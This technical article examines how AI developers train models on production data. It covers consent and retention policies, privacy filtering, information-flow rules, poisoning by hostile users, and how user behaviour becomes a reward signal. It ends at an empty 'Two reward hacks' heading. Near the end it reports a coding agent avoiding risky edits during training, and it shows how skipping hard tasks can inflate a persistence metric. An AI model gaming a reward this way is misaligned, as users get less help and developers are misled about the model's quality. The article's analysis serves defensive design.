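# Letting production data into model training: design trade-offs and security when models are updated continuously

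## Training, deployment and the boundary between them

Production data is what the software around an AI model records while people use it, including inputs, outputs, user actions and explicit feedback. It can show, for example, whether a programmer kept the suggested code, rewrote it, complained or gave up. This data is usually the best evidence developers have of how well the model works in real use, so they want to train the next version on it. But anyone who can use the product can also add to this data, and honest users put private information in it.

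The *permeability* of the boundary between use and training is how much production data may influence the model, including which kinds of data and after what processing. "Controlled permeability" means setting that amount deliberately, and is a descriptive phrase rather than an established term.

### From weights to a deployed model

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a fixed procedure that uses them to compute how likely each possible next word is. Training means changing the weights. It begins with pre-training, which *Beyond Static Models* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes as learning to predict the next piece of text across a huge collection of books, websites and papers.

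Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, more carefully chosen set of examples, often instructions paired with good responses. It turns a model that can only continue a text into one that follows instructions. Developers also use it to specialise a model in a particular subject, such as a company's own code.

In reinforcement learning, the model produces an output, some procedure scores it, and training shifts the weights so that high-scoring outputs become more likely, without needing a correct answer to copy. The score, called the reward signal, can come from a program that runs code the model wrote and checks the result, from a second model fitted to human preferences, or from what users do with the output.

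A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model's weights at one moment. Developers can test it, deploy it, or go back to it if a newer one turns out badly.

Developers usually train a model, freeze its weights, evaluate it and then deploy it. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) points out that the freezing step is easy to miss. Frozen weights stay the same however many people use the model, so users get the same model that testers examined. A frozen model can still seem to remember people, because the product can store notes or fetch documents and add them to the model's input without changing the weights (a later section compares the places where a system can store what it learns).

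Production data can still enter training when the deployed model is frozen. A developer can collect feedback for months, train a new checkpoint on it, then test and release that checkpoint. The UK National Cyber Security Centre's *Machine learning principles* deliberately defines continual learning broadly, to include any case in which data collected during operation affects the model's behaviour. This covers quarterly retraining on user feedback as well as hourly updating. For most products, it is therefore more useful to ask how much and how fast they learn from their users than whether they do.

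### Why developers want production data

Much of the case for training on production data rests on the weakness of simulated environments, in which a coding model works on a practice project and a program scores the result. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues at Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, write in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that the computer is fairly easy to simulate but the person directing the work is not. A common workaround is to have another language model play the user. *UserProxyBench* (2026) notes that these simulated users are now used in reinforcement learning as well as in tests. In one of its examples, a simulated customer volunteers a phone number before the agent asks for it, so the agent no longer has to gather that information, which was the purpose of the task.

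Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, measured how closely simulated users match real ones. They had 451 real people take the simulated customer's place in 165 airline and retail customer-service tasks, with the same agent, and compared 31 simulators with them on an index from 0 to 100. The index averages four measures of conversational behaviour, one of whether the agent succeeds as often as it does with humans, and one of whether the simulator's ratings match human ratings. The best simulator scored 76.0, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 against each other. Simulators gave all their information at once and quietly changed course when the agent made a mistake, whereas people pushed back. This creates an "easy mode" that makes agents look better than they are. Outside the GPT series, more capable models were not reliably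 better at playing users, so the gap may not close as models improve.

*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that changing which model played the user moved an agent's success rate by up to 9 percentage points. Tests with simulated users underestimated the agent's performance on hard tasks and overestimated it on moderately difficult ones. Simulated users were least accurate as substitutes for speakers of African American and Indian English.

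Both studies concern testing, and the human customers in Zhou and colleagues' experiment were crowd workers playing a role. The studies show that simulated users misrepresent real ones, but they don't establish that logged behaviour is a reliable training signal. It can also mislead, for example when a programmer keeps a bad edit because it is late on a Friday.

Developers have two other reasons to update a model after deployment. First, a model trained in January has no information about a software library released in March, and Chen and colleagues observe that repeating pre-training on fresh data costs too much to do often. This is probably the weaker reason, since a product can often fetch the new documentation and put it in the model's input. The second reason is repeated mistakes, which are harder to fix that way. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative describes a hypothetical coding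 assistant that makes the same error in a codebase after a hundred corrections. The corrections are all in the log, but a frozen model doesn't learn from them.

### Whether a deployed model should ever stop learning

Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026) argue in *Position*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, that deployed reinforcement learning should be continual. They start from an existing definition, on which a problem calls for continual learning if the best agents never stop learning. A checkers program that has solved the game can stop learning. Most deployed systems can't reach that point, because the world is more complicated than anything the model can represent or the developer can practically train for. After release, the system's own actions also change its users, outside conditions shift, the developer's goals change, and situations arise that training never covered.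 If a reward signal keeps arriving, a system that ignores it performs worse than it could.

The best evidence for continuous updating comes from ride-hailing. In 2021, after long experiments that alternated between policies and compared the outcomes, Lyft deployed an algorithm for matching drivers to riders that updated itself from live results. It brought in more than $30 million of additional revenue a year. It is less clear how far this result applies to language models, because a completed ride is harder to fake than a click of approval, and a matching algorithm doesn't train on pages of customers' private text. Cursor's code-completion model, Tab, is a closer case. According to Cursor, a version trained on live user reactions made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, with a 28% higher acceptance rate. This comparison between two versions of a product cannot separate the effect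 of frequent updating from the effects of other changes.

Behdin and colleagues also grant that periodic retraining is a legitimate way to keep learning. The remaining dispute is over how long the gaps between updates should be and whether a person or the system decides when to make one. Their argument covers only deployments where the reward signal exists and "can be trusted". They give click-through rates and suggestion acceptance as examples of reliable feedback, but in a product open to the public, some of the people clicking may want to damage it.

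The main reason to freeze a model is to know what one has deployed. If a government institute tests a frozen model for dangerous capabilities, its report stays accurate until the next release, whereas a report on a model that keeps changing goes out of date (discussed in the section on the threat model). The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative adds that the effects of training a model to refuse harmful requests are stored in the same weights as everything else it has learned, so an update meant to improve its coding can also weaken its refusals.

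Behdin and colleagues reply that fixed systems are no safer, because they either degrade or need people to intervene. They seem right about degradation. A coding model that keeps recommending a library after researchers have found a vulnerability in it becomes less safe even though the model has not changed. Human intervention is a drawback, as they suggest, but it also gives someone the chance to refuse an update. The NCSC takes a middle position. It says that continual learning can correct errors and give attackers a moving target, but warns that it lets "possibly untrusted sources" change the model's logic, and advises developers to treat a retrained model as a new one.

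### Two directions across the boundary

Letting production data into training creates two risks. Untrusted data can damage the model, which is an integrity problem, and the model's outputs can reveal information learned from private data, which is a confidentiality problem. Computer security has had formal rules for both since the 1970s.

*Secure Computer Systems* (Bell and LaPadula, 1973) sets out rules to protect confidentiality. A process may not read data more secret than its own level or write to a less secret level. Information can therefore move to more secret levels but never to less secret ones.

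Ross Anderson recounts in *Multilevel security* that Ken Biba reversed these rules in 1975 to protect integrity. Under Biba's rules, a process may not read data less trustworthy than itself or write to anything more trustworthy, so information can flow from more trustworthy places to less trustworthy ones but not back.

If the model ranks above its users on one shared scale, Bell and LaPadula's rules let user data into the model but forbid the model to answer. Biba's rules let the model answer its users but not learn from their data. Applying both sets of rules stops all information flow between the model and its users, a result that Sandhu states in general form in *Lattice-Based Access Control Models* (1993).

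Sandhu's more useful version gives everything two separate labels, one for secrecy (*s*) and one for trust (*t*). Information may flow from X to Y only if *s*(X) ≤ *s*(Y) and *t*(X) ≥ *t*(Y). A frozen model built from vetted public data has low secrecy and high trust, so its answers may go to anyone.

Suppose the model trains on customer A's data and serves customer B. Learning from A requires *s*(A) ≤ *s*(model), and answering B requires *s*(model) ≤ *s*(B). It follows that *s*(A) ≤ *s*(B), so B must have clearance for whatever A typed. The model also learns from B and serves A, so the same must hold in reverse. Meanwhile, *t*(A) ≥ *t*(model) must hold for every contributor, which caps the model's trust label at that of its least trustworthy user. A system that learns from its users can therefore obey both sets of rules only if those users have no secrets from one another and nobody relies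 on the model more than they would on its least trustworthy user. An assistant for one small team might come close to meeting these conditions, but a public product can't.

This result concerns guarantees, so the rules assume that information flows wherever it could, even though a given edit may leave no recoverable trace in the weights. That assumption is hard to discard because any part of an ordinary model's training data can affect any output, as Tiwari, Gururangan and colleagues (2023) write in *Information Flow Control in Machine Learning through Modular Model Architecture*. They describe a company that wants a coding assistant trained on its own repositories. Engineers may see code they have no permission to read if the company trains the assistant on all of them, but limiting training to code everyone may read makes the assistant worse.

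Tiwari and colleagues address this by training a separate small module for each body of data and switching on only the modules whose data the current user may read. This restores the confidentiality guarantee. On the small, older models GPT-2 and OPT, it also improved a standard measure of prediction by 38% on text and 44–62% on code, compared with training on public data alone. But Tiwari and colleagues say that one module for each of millions of users would cost too much. False feedback can also still corrupt the module trained on it.

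Most systems instead make exceptions. Sandhu describes a sanitising process that may read secret material and pass on a cleaned version, even though no direct route exists from secret to public. In a learning system, this job is done by the filter that strips passwords from logs and by the release gate, the tests and decisions a checkpoint must pass before it serves users. Anderson notes that most real applications need some trusted component like this, and that Bell and LaPadula's model doesn't help protect it. He also recalls John McLean's "System Z", in which an administrator would temporarily declassify any file on request, so low-level users could read everything without any formal rule being broken. A release gate that passes every checkpoint would likewise satisfy the rules but provide no protection.

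### Five settings

What the boundary between training and deployment allows depends on its exceptions, so it helps to be able to describe them. In computer security, *Declassification* (2009) sorts deliberate releases of secret information by what is released, who releases it and where in the system the release happens. Five settings can similarly describe the exceptions that allow training on production data.

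The first setting is which data may enter training, from star ratings to whole conversations. The second is how that data is processed beforehand. The third is how often the model changes, measured by the length of the update cycle, which runs from collecting data to deploying the checkpoint trained on it. The fourth is whose model changes. The NCSC points out that learning on one person's device need not affect anyone else's copy, while a change to shared weights reaches every user. The fifth is who approves the change. The table shows the typical settings for four common designs.

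| Setting | No production data | Periodic batch retraining | Updates every few hours | Learning during the conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which data | Public, purchased or simulated data only | Logs and feedback from weeks or months | Recent reactions to the current checkpoint | Each message or correction as it arrives |
| What processing | Ordinary dataset checks | Filtering, removal of private details, human labelling | Automatic filtering and conversion to a reward signal | Whatever can run in seconds |
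| How often | With each new version | Every few months | Several times a day | Continuously |
| Whose model changes | Everyone's | Everyone's | Usually everyone's | One user's or everyone's |
| Who approves | People | People, with test results | Automated tests, with people on call | Nobody case by case; limits fixed in advance |

Even in the most closed design, users influence the next version of the model, because developers read their complaints before deciding what to build. This influence is slow and passes through human judgement.

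The settings also constrain one another. Some reinforcement-learning methods need on-policy data, meaning data generated by the same version of the model that is being trained. Each update makes existing logs less useful for these methods, which pushes developers towards short update cycles that leave little time for human approval.

A hypothetical coding assistant serves programmers at many companies from one set of weights. The software logs which of its edits they keep and how they reply, and a pipeline turns those reactions into a reward signal. Every five hours, a new checkpoint that has passed automated tests replaces the old one for all users. Five hours is the shortest interval that Jackson and colleagues report for Cursor's coding model Composer; the rest of the example is invented.

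At one update every five hours, the assistant goes through about 1,752 update cycles a year, compared with four for a developer who retrains every quarter. If a reviewer needed 24 hours to examine one checkpoint, four more would come due before the review was over. If a programmer at a bank pastes a password into a request at nine in the morning, that request may by mid-afternoon have helped train the model used by a student on another continent.

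## Choosing which production data may enter training

Whether the bank programmer's password can reach a training run depends first on which account the programmer used. The large providers normally keep conversations under a business plan out of training, whatever they contain, but may train on conversations from a personal account by default. Before a pipeline copies the conversation to the training machines, it must still be within the retention limit and pass a filter for personal information and some quality checks.

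### Account tier and consent

Since 24 April 2026, GitHub has allowed model training on data from everyone on the individual plans of its coding assistant, Copilot (Free, Pro and Pro+), unless they opt out. It excludes customers on the Business and Enterprise plans and any repository that an enterprise owns. People who had already refused to share data for product improvement stay opted out.

For everyone else, GitHub may collect prompts, the code shown to the model, the code around the cursor, and the outputs a user accepts or modifies. It may also collect comments, documentation, file names, the repository's structure, how the user navigates it, and thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings. GitHub does not train on private repositories "at rest", meaning files in storage, but code that Copilot processes when someone uses it in a private repository can enter training.

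This is not quite a consent setting. GitHub's *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* gives "legitimate interest" as the legal basis in the UK and the European Economic Area, which means GitHub relies on its own justified purpose rather than on the user's agreement. Anthropic asks more directly. Its *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) required existing users to choose a setting by 8 October 2025 to keep using its assistant, Claude. OpenAI enrols individuals by default, according to its *What if I want to keep my history on*.

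Under the *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, Google ties training to whether its Gemini apps save a user's activity. For developers who build on its models, the *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* allow Google to use unpaid requests to improve its products and to show them to human reviewers, but not paid ones. In the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK, unpaid requests get the same protection as paid ones.

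The table compares the policies in force in late 2026.

| Company | Individual users | Business users | What can still enter after a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | On by default for ChatGPT Free, Plus and Pro | Off by default for Business, Enterprise, Edu, Healthcare and the API | Conversations sent with feedback |
| Anthropic | Free, Pro and Max users choose | Consumer training setting does not apply to Claude for Work or the API | Conversations sent with feedback; chats flagged for safety review |
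| Google | On while the Gemini "Keep activity" setting is on | No training on Workspace content without permission | Feedback, with the previous 24 hours of chats; anonymised data made from chats |
| GitHub | On by default for Copilot Free, Pro and Pro+ | Excluded | No exception listed |

A user who has refused training can still make a whole conversation available for it by clicking thumbs-down on a bad answer. Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* adds that raw content from connected services such as Google Drive is excluded from training unless the user copies it into the chat. Google also treats business customers differently on feedback, which it does not use to train the generative models behind Workspace.

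Software can filter by account tier without judging what a conversation contains. This means it can miss confidential data in personal accounts, such as a bank's code that an employee has pasted in. Washington State University's *GitHub Copilot Interaction Data Usage Policy* (2026) lets staff use personal Copilot plans with university code only if they turn training off and get written approval first. GitHub's exclusion of enterprise-owned repositories protects some of the code used in personal accounts, but probably not code that someone has copied into a project of their own.

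Consent settings do nothing at all against an attacker, who will simply leave sharing switched on.

### How long the record lasts

A user's choice about training often changes how long the provider stores the data. According to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, the company may keep chats in its training pipelines for up to five years, in de-identified form, if the user allows training. If the user refuses, it usually keeps them for 30 days. Google deletes saved Gemini activity after 18 months by default, but keeps human-reviewed chats for up to three years, even if the user deletes them. OpenAI removes deleted chats within 30 days unless it has already de-identified them and separated them from the account, or must keep them for legal or security reasons.

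A short retention period limits what a thief can steal and what later checkpoints can learn. It cannot undo training that has already happened, which is a serious limitation when updates are frequent. At one update every five hours, a 30-day retention period spans 144 updates. Even if the programmer notices the password and deletes the chat the next morning, four or five checkpoints may already have trained on it. Anthropic says that deleting a chat keeps it out of future training, but not out of runs in progress or finished models. A later section covers the harder problem of removing information from weights.

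A waiting period before training would help more here than a shorter retention period. If the pipeline held every conversation for 48 hours, users would have time to withdraw anything they shared by mistake. But the data would be nearly ten checkpoints old when training began, which is a drawback for methods that need on-policy data.

Storing a conversation also doesn't imply permission to train on it. Since 9 June 2026, Anthropic has kept prompts and outputs from its most capable models for 30 days, even for most business customers who had arranged for it to store nothing. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that the purpose is to detect misuse that only becomes visible across many requests. Staff can read these records only through a logged route, for example after an automated system flags something. A training pipeline therefore has to check why each record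 was stored, because many stored records may not be used for training.

### Removing personal information

The programmer's conversation is now eligible for training, but it still contains the password. GitHub, Anthropic and OpenAI describe filters for this stage, and OpenAI has published detailed measurements of one. In April 2026 the company released Privacy Filter, a small model that anyone can download and run on a laptop. OpenAI uses a fine-tuned version in its own privacy work.

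Privacy Filter labels each token (a word or piece of a word) with one of eight categories or leaves it unlabelled. The categories are names, addresses, email addresses, phone numbers, private web addresses, dates, account numbers, and secrets such as passwords and API keys. A second step joins the labelled tokens into continuous stretches of text, which other software can mask or delete.

Recall is the share of real identifiers that such a filter finds, and precision is the share of flagged items that are real identifiers. On PII-Masking-300k, a large set of synthetic texts in several languages, OpenAI (2026) measured 98.0% recall and 94.0% precision. On real code containing credentials, recall was 96.5% but precision was only 74.7%, so about a quarter of what the filter flagged was harmless; hashes and sample passwords look much like real secrets.

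These results depend heavily on context. OpenAI also wrote short English examples in which a clue such as "my home landline number" came before the identifier, came after it, or was missing. Recall fell from 86% with the clue in front to 58% with no clue overall, and from 71% to 36% for secrets. So the filter has a fair chance of catching a password introduced as one, but will probably miss one that the programmer types alone in answer to a question.

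It also misses credentials in new formats and secrets split up by surrounding code. When OpenAI put unusual spacing inside identifiers, recall was 63%. In a comparison across languages, recall was 96% for English, 74% for Bengali and 72% for Turkish, so more private details would remain in the training set for speakers of some languages than for others.

To see what these rates mean at scale, suppose a million conversations contain two identifiers each, which is an invented figure. The number left after filtering is

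conversations × identifiers per conversation × (1 − recall).

| Condition in OpenAI's tests | Recall | Identifiers left out of 2,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard benchmark | 98.0% | 40,000 |
| Clue before the identifier | 86.3% | 274,000 |
| Clue after the identifier | 70.5% | 590,000 |
| No clue | 58.4% | 832,000 |

This is rough, partly because the benchmark figure counts tokens rather than whole identifiers. OpenAI also designed the clue tests to be hard, while real traffic would include easy cases too. A developer would have to label a sample of its own logs by hand to know which row is closest. Fine-tuning can help a lot. On a set of legal and medical questions, it raised F1, a score that combines precision and recall, from 54% to 96%.

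A long session is more likely to leak an identifier than the filter's average recall suggests. If a session contains 20 identifiers, recall is 98% and misses are independent, the filter has about a 67% chance (0.98²⁰) of catching them all. Misses usually aren't independent, because a filter that fails on an unusual surname is likely to fail on it every time. Fewer sessions then leak than this estimate implies, but the same name gets through repeatedly.

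Developers can set Privacy Filter to flag more text so that it misses less. In code, this could seriously harm the model, since a model trained on files full of masks may learn to write masks. No setting makes the filter detect trade secrets. An unreleased pricing algorithm contains no name, phone number or password, so the filter leaves it unchanged. This is the best argument for excluding business accounts altogether instead of relying on a filter to clean their data.

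### Quality checks and provenance

The remaining checks test whether an example is worth learning from and whether someone has tampered with it. Removing duplicates helps a little with both. OpenAI (2025) describes it as a way to reduce the chance that a model learns private details from its pre-training data. In chat logs, it would also stop someone from gaining influence by sending the same text repeatedly, but it would not stop someone who sent many paraphrases instead.

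Companies sometimes train on data that their abuse filters catch. Anthropic, for example, may use flagged conversations to train the models that enforce its usage policy, regardless of the user's training preference. This seems sensible because those models need examples of abuse, but the pipeline then has to keep two training sets separate.

An earlier edition of OWASP's *3. Development-time threats*, a guide from a software security non-profit, suggests a statistical test for tampering. A developer trains several models on random parts of the dataset, runs every example through all of them and compares the results. This requires several extra training runs, which are hard to fit into a five-hour cycle. Any test for unusual examples will also tend to throw out data from honest users with unusual habits, while a careful attacker can send examples that look ordinary, as described in the section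 on poisoning.

The same guide recommends storing hashes, short fingerprints computed from data, and checking them regularly. If somebody edits a stored conversation, its hash no longer matches. These checks can't detect a thumbs-up that was already false when the system computed its hash.

A hash is one part of a provenance record, which documents where an example came from and what has happened to it. For the programmer's conversation, a useful record would include the account tier, the training setting at the time, the checkpoint that produced the answers, the filters applied and the later checkpoints that trained on it. The developer can use the record to remove examples later, for instance when 300 accounts turn out to belong to one person.

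Keeping data traceable to its contributor conflicts with a common privacy measure. According to Anthropic's *How Do You Use Personal Data in Model Training?*, the company separates chats from user IDs before using them. If a developer destroys that link completely, it can no longer find a particular attacker's or user's contributions. Opt-out promises also depend on the link. Anthropic promises not to use a person's earlier chats in future training once they turn the setting off, so those chats must stay linked to the account until then. GitHub promises that opt-outs "travel with the data" to Microsoft, but it stops collecting data only from the moment a user opts out.

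A reasonable compromise is to replace each user ID with a random code and keep the list that links the two somewhere more secure. Engineers can then group examples by contributor without knowing who the contributors are. But the data is no longer anonymous, and the list becomes a target for attackers.

### Moving data into the training environment

Software companies normally separate development, where engineers write and test code, from production, where real customers use it. Development has more tools installed and more people with access. IANS Research's *Using Production Data in AI Development* cites development's looser governance and security controls as the reason for keeping production data out of it. Engineers test with invented customer data instead.

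That arrangement doesn't work when the product is a model trained on real conversations. If the company follows the old rule strictly, it has nothing to train on, and if it makes an exception but changes nothing else, millions of conversations end up in the less protected environment. Control 8.31 of ISO 27002, an international security standard, requires the separation of development, test and production. According to the current edition of OWASP's *3. Development-time threats*, the control covers AI only partly, because the sensitive data is typically in development.

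OWASP recommends dividing development into separate areas, each with its own access rules. Application engineers, who build the product around the model, work in one area and may need to read some training data but rarely to change it. Data engineers collect and clean the data in a second area, and a third is only for training. Data bought or downloaded from outside and data collected in operation each have their own area. RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle* similarly recommends isolating training environments and giving people the least access they need.

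For the coding assistant, the raw log would stay in the operational area. The data-engineering area would receive eligible conversations, remove identifiers and attach provenance records. Only the cleaned examples would go to training, where nobody would need to see the originals. An application engineer's stolen laptop would then expose very little, and a malicious software package in the data-engineering area could not directly alter the model's weights.

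The separation also allows a final inspection, because the training area can test incoming data without trusting the areas that prepared it. But separation does little against a poisoned example that arrived through the product, since that example is allowed through every one of these transfers.

Continuous updating also weakens the separation between data areas. OWASP notes that when a model trains continuously on data collected at runtime, some of the training data is in the runtime environment and needs protection there. With a transfer every five hours, an automated service also needs standing permission to read from one area and write to the next, and anyone who takes over that service gets the same permission.

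### Who is left in the sample

After these exclusions, the training set consists mostly of conversations from free and individual users who left sharing on. This protects business customers, but it leaves few examples of their work, which the developer most wants the model to do well. A bank's programmers maintain old systems under strict rules, while students and hobbyists start new projects and may keep suggestions that a bank's reviewers would reject.

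The size of the resulting error has a simple form. Let *p* be the share of all use that is eligible for training, and let *m*₁ and *m*₀ be the average of some measure, such as how often users accept a suggestion, among eligible and excluded users. The eligible average differs from the average for everyone by

(1 − *p*)(*m*₁ − *m*₀).

Suppose 40% of use is eligible for training, and eligible users accept 30% of suggestions while excluded users accept 20%. The acceptance rate in the training data is then 30%, while the rate across all use is 24%. Collecting ten times as many conversations from the same people would not reduce this error. Giving more weight to eligible users who resemble the excluded ones can reduce it, but only if such users exist and the developer can identify them.

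Excluding business accounts also increases an attacker's share of the remaining data. Suppose an attacker produces 10,000 of 10 million conversations, or 0.1%. If only 4 million are eligible for training, including all of the attacker's, that share rises to 0.25%. In general, if a fraction *p* of conversations is eligible, the attacker's share grows by a factor of 1/*p*.

The remaining accounts are also the easiest to obtain. An attacker would need a contract or a stolen login to get data into training through a business plan that shares its data, whereas a free plan requires little more than an email address. People who delete a ChatGPT account can sign up again with the same email address after 30 days, and usually with the same phone number, unless OpenAI had disabled the account for breaking its rules. An attacker may not even need an account. Brigham Young University's guide *ChatGPT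 privacy, model training and more* has separate instructions for turning off training while logged out, which implies that logged-out conversations can be used for training.

Developers can partly correct the mix by finding professional users who agree to take part. OpenAI lets some organisations opt in. In the year before its policy change, GitHub trained on interactions from Microsoft employees. It reports that this raised acceptance rates in several programming languages, but gives no figures, and it planned to add its own employees' data. Staff at a software company are not typical programmers either, but their employer knows who they are, and an outsider can't join them just by signing up. Their data could also serve as a check on the rest. If a new checkpoint does better with individual users but worse with employees, the sample may be making the model worse for professional programmers.

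## Turning user behaviour into a training signal

A conversation that has passed every filter still needs a score before it can be used for reinforcement learning. Suppose the coding assistant rewrites a function, and the programmer keeps the edit and types "now do the same in the other file". The pipeline has to turn that reaction into a number. Training will then increase whatever the number measures, whether or not that helps programmers.

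### Explicit and implicit feedback

Explicit feedback is a judgement a user gives on purpose, such as a thumbs-down or a choice between two answers. Implicit feedback is ordinary behaviour that developers treat as a judgement, such as accepting a suggestion or keeping an edit.

Explicit feedback is easier to interpret, but users rarely give it. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a Meta chatbot on the "Love" reactions that users left on about 0.1% of its messages. In an A/B test, which compares versions by randomly assigning users to them, one new version received 9.7% more Love reactions. Even with a million prompts for each version, the 95% confidence interval ran from under 1% to almost 19%. A developer who updates every five hours could hardly tell a good checkpoint from a bad one with a signal this sparse.

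Implicit feedback is far more plentiful than explicit feedback. Cursor's code-completion model, Tab, runs whenever a programmer types a character or moves the cursor. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain report in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* that it handles more than 400 million requests a day. But this behaviour is hard to interpret. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an open-source reconstruction of the Tab system in which a suggestion counts as rejected if the user doesn't press the Tab key within 10 seconds, even if the user has only stepped away from the keyboard.

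Acceptance rate can also favour the wrong suggestions. According to GitHub's *The road to better completions*, the company first optimised Copilot for the highest possible acceptance rate, then realised that this could reward large numbers of short, simple suggestions. GitHub now also counts how many accepted characters stay in the code.

Cursor measures something similar for its coding agent. *Continually improving our agent harness* (Heule and Katz) defines "Keep Rate" as the fraction of the agent's changes that remain in the codebase after fixed intervals. Cursor also uses a language model to judge from users' replies whether they were satisfied. A request for the next feature suggests that the agent succeeded, while a pasted error report suggests that it didn't.

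| Signal | Typical delay | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs-up or heart | Seconds to minutes | Few people respond, and a pleasant tone attracts approval |
| Choice between two answers | As long as it takes to read both | Users can compare only what they can see and understand |
| Suggestion accepted | Seconds | Short, obvious suggestions do well; users may accept text and then rewrite it |
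| Follow-up message | Minutes to hours | Some dissatisfied users just leave, and software may misread the rest |
| Edit still present later | Hours to weeks | Abandoned projects keep bad code, and changed plans remove good code |

Slower signals are often closer to what the developer cares about. An edit that survives a week of testing is better evidence than a keypress, but by then an assistant updated every five hours has gone through more than 30 newer checkpoints.

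### From a keypress to a reward

Tab shows how a developer can build a reward from one of these signals. The product has to predict the programmer's next edit and decide whether the prediction is worth showing, because wrong suggestions are distracting. Copilot once made this decision with a separate filter. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain cite a 2022 finding that the filter computed a score from 11 features, such as the programming language, and hid any suggestion that scored below 15%. Cursor instead trained Tab's model to decide when not to make a suggestion.

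In a simplified version of its reward, an accepted suggestion scores 0.75, a rejected one scores −0.25, and showing nothing scores 0. If users accept a suggestion with probability *p*, the average reward for showing it is

0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25.

Showing a suggestion therefore beats showing nothing only when *p* is above 25%. A suggestion with a 40% chance of acceptance is worth 0.15 on average, and one with a 10% chance −0.15. The threshold is a product decision, since it implies that one accepted suggestion makes up for three rejected ones. Cursor's actual reward also accounts for a suggestion's size and the chance to suggest edits elsewhere in the file.

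The resulting model, released in September 2025, made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. If the 28% is a relative increase and the number of requests stayed the same, users accepted about as many suggestions as before, since 0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01. For example, if the old model showed 100 suggestions and users accepted 30, the new one would show 79 and users would again accept about 30, so rejections would fall from 70 to 49. That would help users concentrate, but the benefit would come from fewer interruptions rather than more useful code.

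### Why fresh data matters

Cursor's method for changing the weights, called a policy gradient, explains much of the pressure for short update cycles. A "policy" here is the model regarded as a rule that gives each possible action a probability. The policy gradient theorem is

∇*J*(θ) = E[*R*(*s*, *a*) ∇ log π(*a* | *s*)].

Here θ stands for the model's weights and *J* for its average reward. The situation *s* might be the code on the screen, and the action *a* might be a suggestion. π(*a* | *s*) is the probability that the model takes that action in that situation, and *R* is the reward it receives. ∇ means the direction of change in the weights that raises a quantity fastest, and E means an average.

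For each logged action, the training system works out which change to the weights would make the action more likely, multiplies that change by the reward, and averages the results. Actions with negative rewards become less likely.

The average has to be over actions the current model would take. Suppose a model chooses between suggestion A, which users accept 60% of the time, and suggestion B, which they accept 40%. Under the Tab reward, A is worth 0.35 and B is worth 0.15. The model has a single weight, the log-odds of choosing A, so raising it makes A more likely. If the model chooses A with probability *x*, the term ∇ log π equals 1 − *x* for A and −*x* for B.

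An old checkpoint chose A and B equally often. Training has since produced a checkpoint that chooses A 90% of the time. With fresh data from the new checkpoint, the gradient is

0.9 × 0.35 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.15 × (−0.9) = +0.018,

so training correctly makes A a little more likely. With the old checkpoint's data, the same calculation gives

0.5 × 0.35 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.15 × (−0.9) = −0.050.

The sign has flipped, so training now makes the better suggestion less likely. This happens because B is overrepresented in the old data, and each example of B has a large effect now that the model rarely chooses it.

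Developers can correct for this, but the methods have drawbacks. Subtracting the old data's average reward (0.25) from each reward gives +0.050, which has the right sign but is nearly three times the correct value. Another method multiplies each example by the ratio of its new probability to its old one, here 1.8 for A and 0.2 for B. This gives the correct value in the example. But in a long response, the ratios for all the tokens multiply together. If the new model gives each of 500 tokens a probability only 1% higher than the old model did, the example counts about 145 times as much, and a few such examples can dominate the update.

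On-policy data avoids these corrections, but the developer can only get it by deploying each new checkpoint and waiting for people to use it. For Tab, one round of deployment and data collection takes 1.5 to 2 hours.

### Cursor's five-hour loop

Composer, Cursor's coding agent, is harder to score than Tab because it reads files, runs commands and makes many edits before the user reacts. Jackson and colleagues describe one update cycle as follows.

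1. Software in the editor records how users respond to the current checkpoint's work.
2. Data pipelines gather billions of tokens from these interactions and convert the responses into rewards.
3. The training system calculates how to adjust all of the model's weights and produces a new checkpoint.
4. Cursor runs the checkpoint through tests, including CursorBench, a set of tasks from its own engineers' coding sessions.
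5. If the tests show no significant regressions, the checkpoint goes live behind Auto, the setting in which Cursor chooses the model for the user.

The short cycle keeps the data fully or almost fully on-policy. Even so, Jackson and colleagues describe the signal as noisy and say it takes large batches to make progress. Users usually respond within an hour of an edit, which leaves time to score it within the cycle, but a bug that surfaces the following week comes too late to affect that score.

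Live feedback supplements Composer's main training. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes large-scale reinforcement learning in simulated coding sessions, with rewards for correct and concise code. Cursor adds smaller rewards for communication and coding style, and penalties for habits such as writing a to-do list and leaving the items unfinished.

In an A/B test of Composer 1.5, the live loop made edits 2.28% more likely to persist in the codebase and dissatisfied follow-ups 3.13% less likely. Latency fell by 10.3%. Cursor doesn't give the number of users, the length of the test, the underlying rates or any measure of uncertainty. It also doesn't say whether the first two changes are relative or in percentage points. If 20% of users had previously sent a dissatisfied follow-up, the new figure would be 19.4% if the change is relative, or 16.9% if it is in percentage points.

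A bigger problem is that the reward probably measured something close to persistence and dissatisfaction. If so, the test is good evidence that training improved what the reward measured, but weak evidence that the code became more correct, more secure or easier to maintain.

Edits can persist more often without getting better. Suppose an agent handles 80 easy tasks, where 90% of its edits persist, and 20 hard tasks, where 50% do. Overall, 82% persist. If the agent stops attempting ten of the hard tasks, the figure rises to 85.6%, although users get less help. Cursor's results don't include how often Composer made an edit, so they can't rule out this effect. The company did see Composer avoid risky edits at one point in training.

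### Two reward hacks

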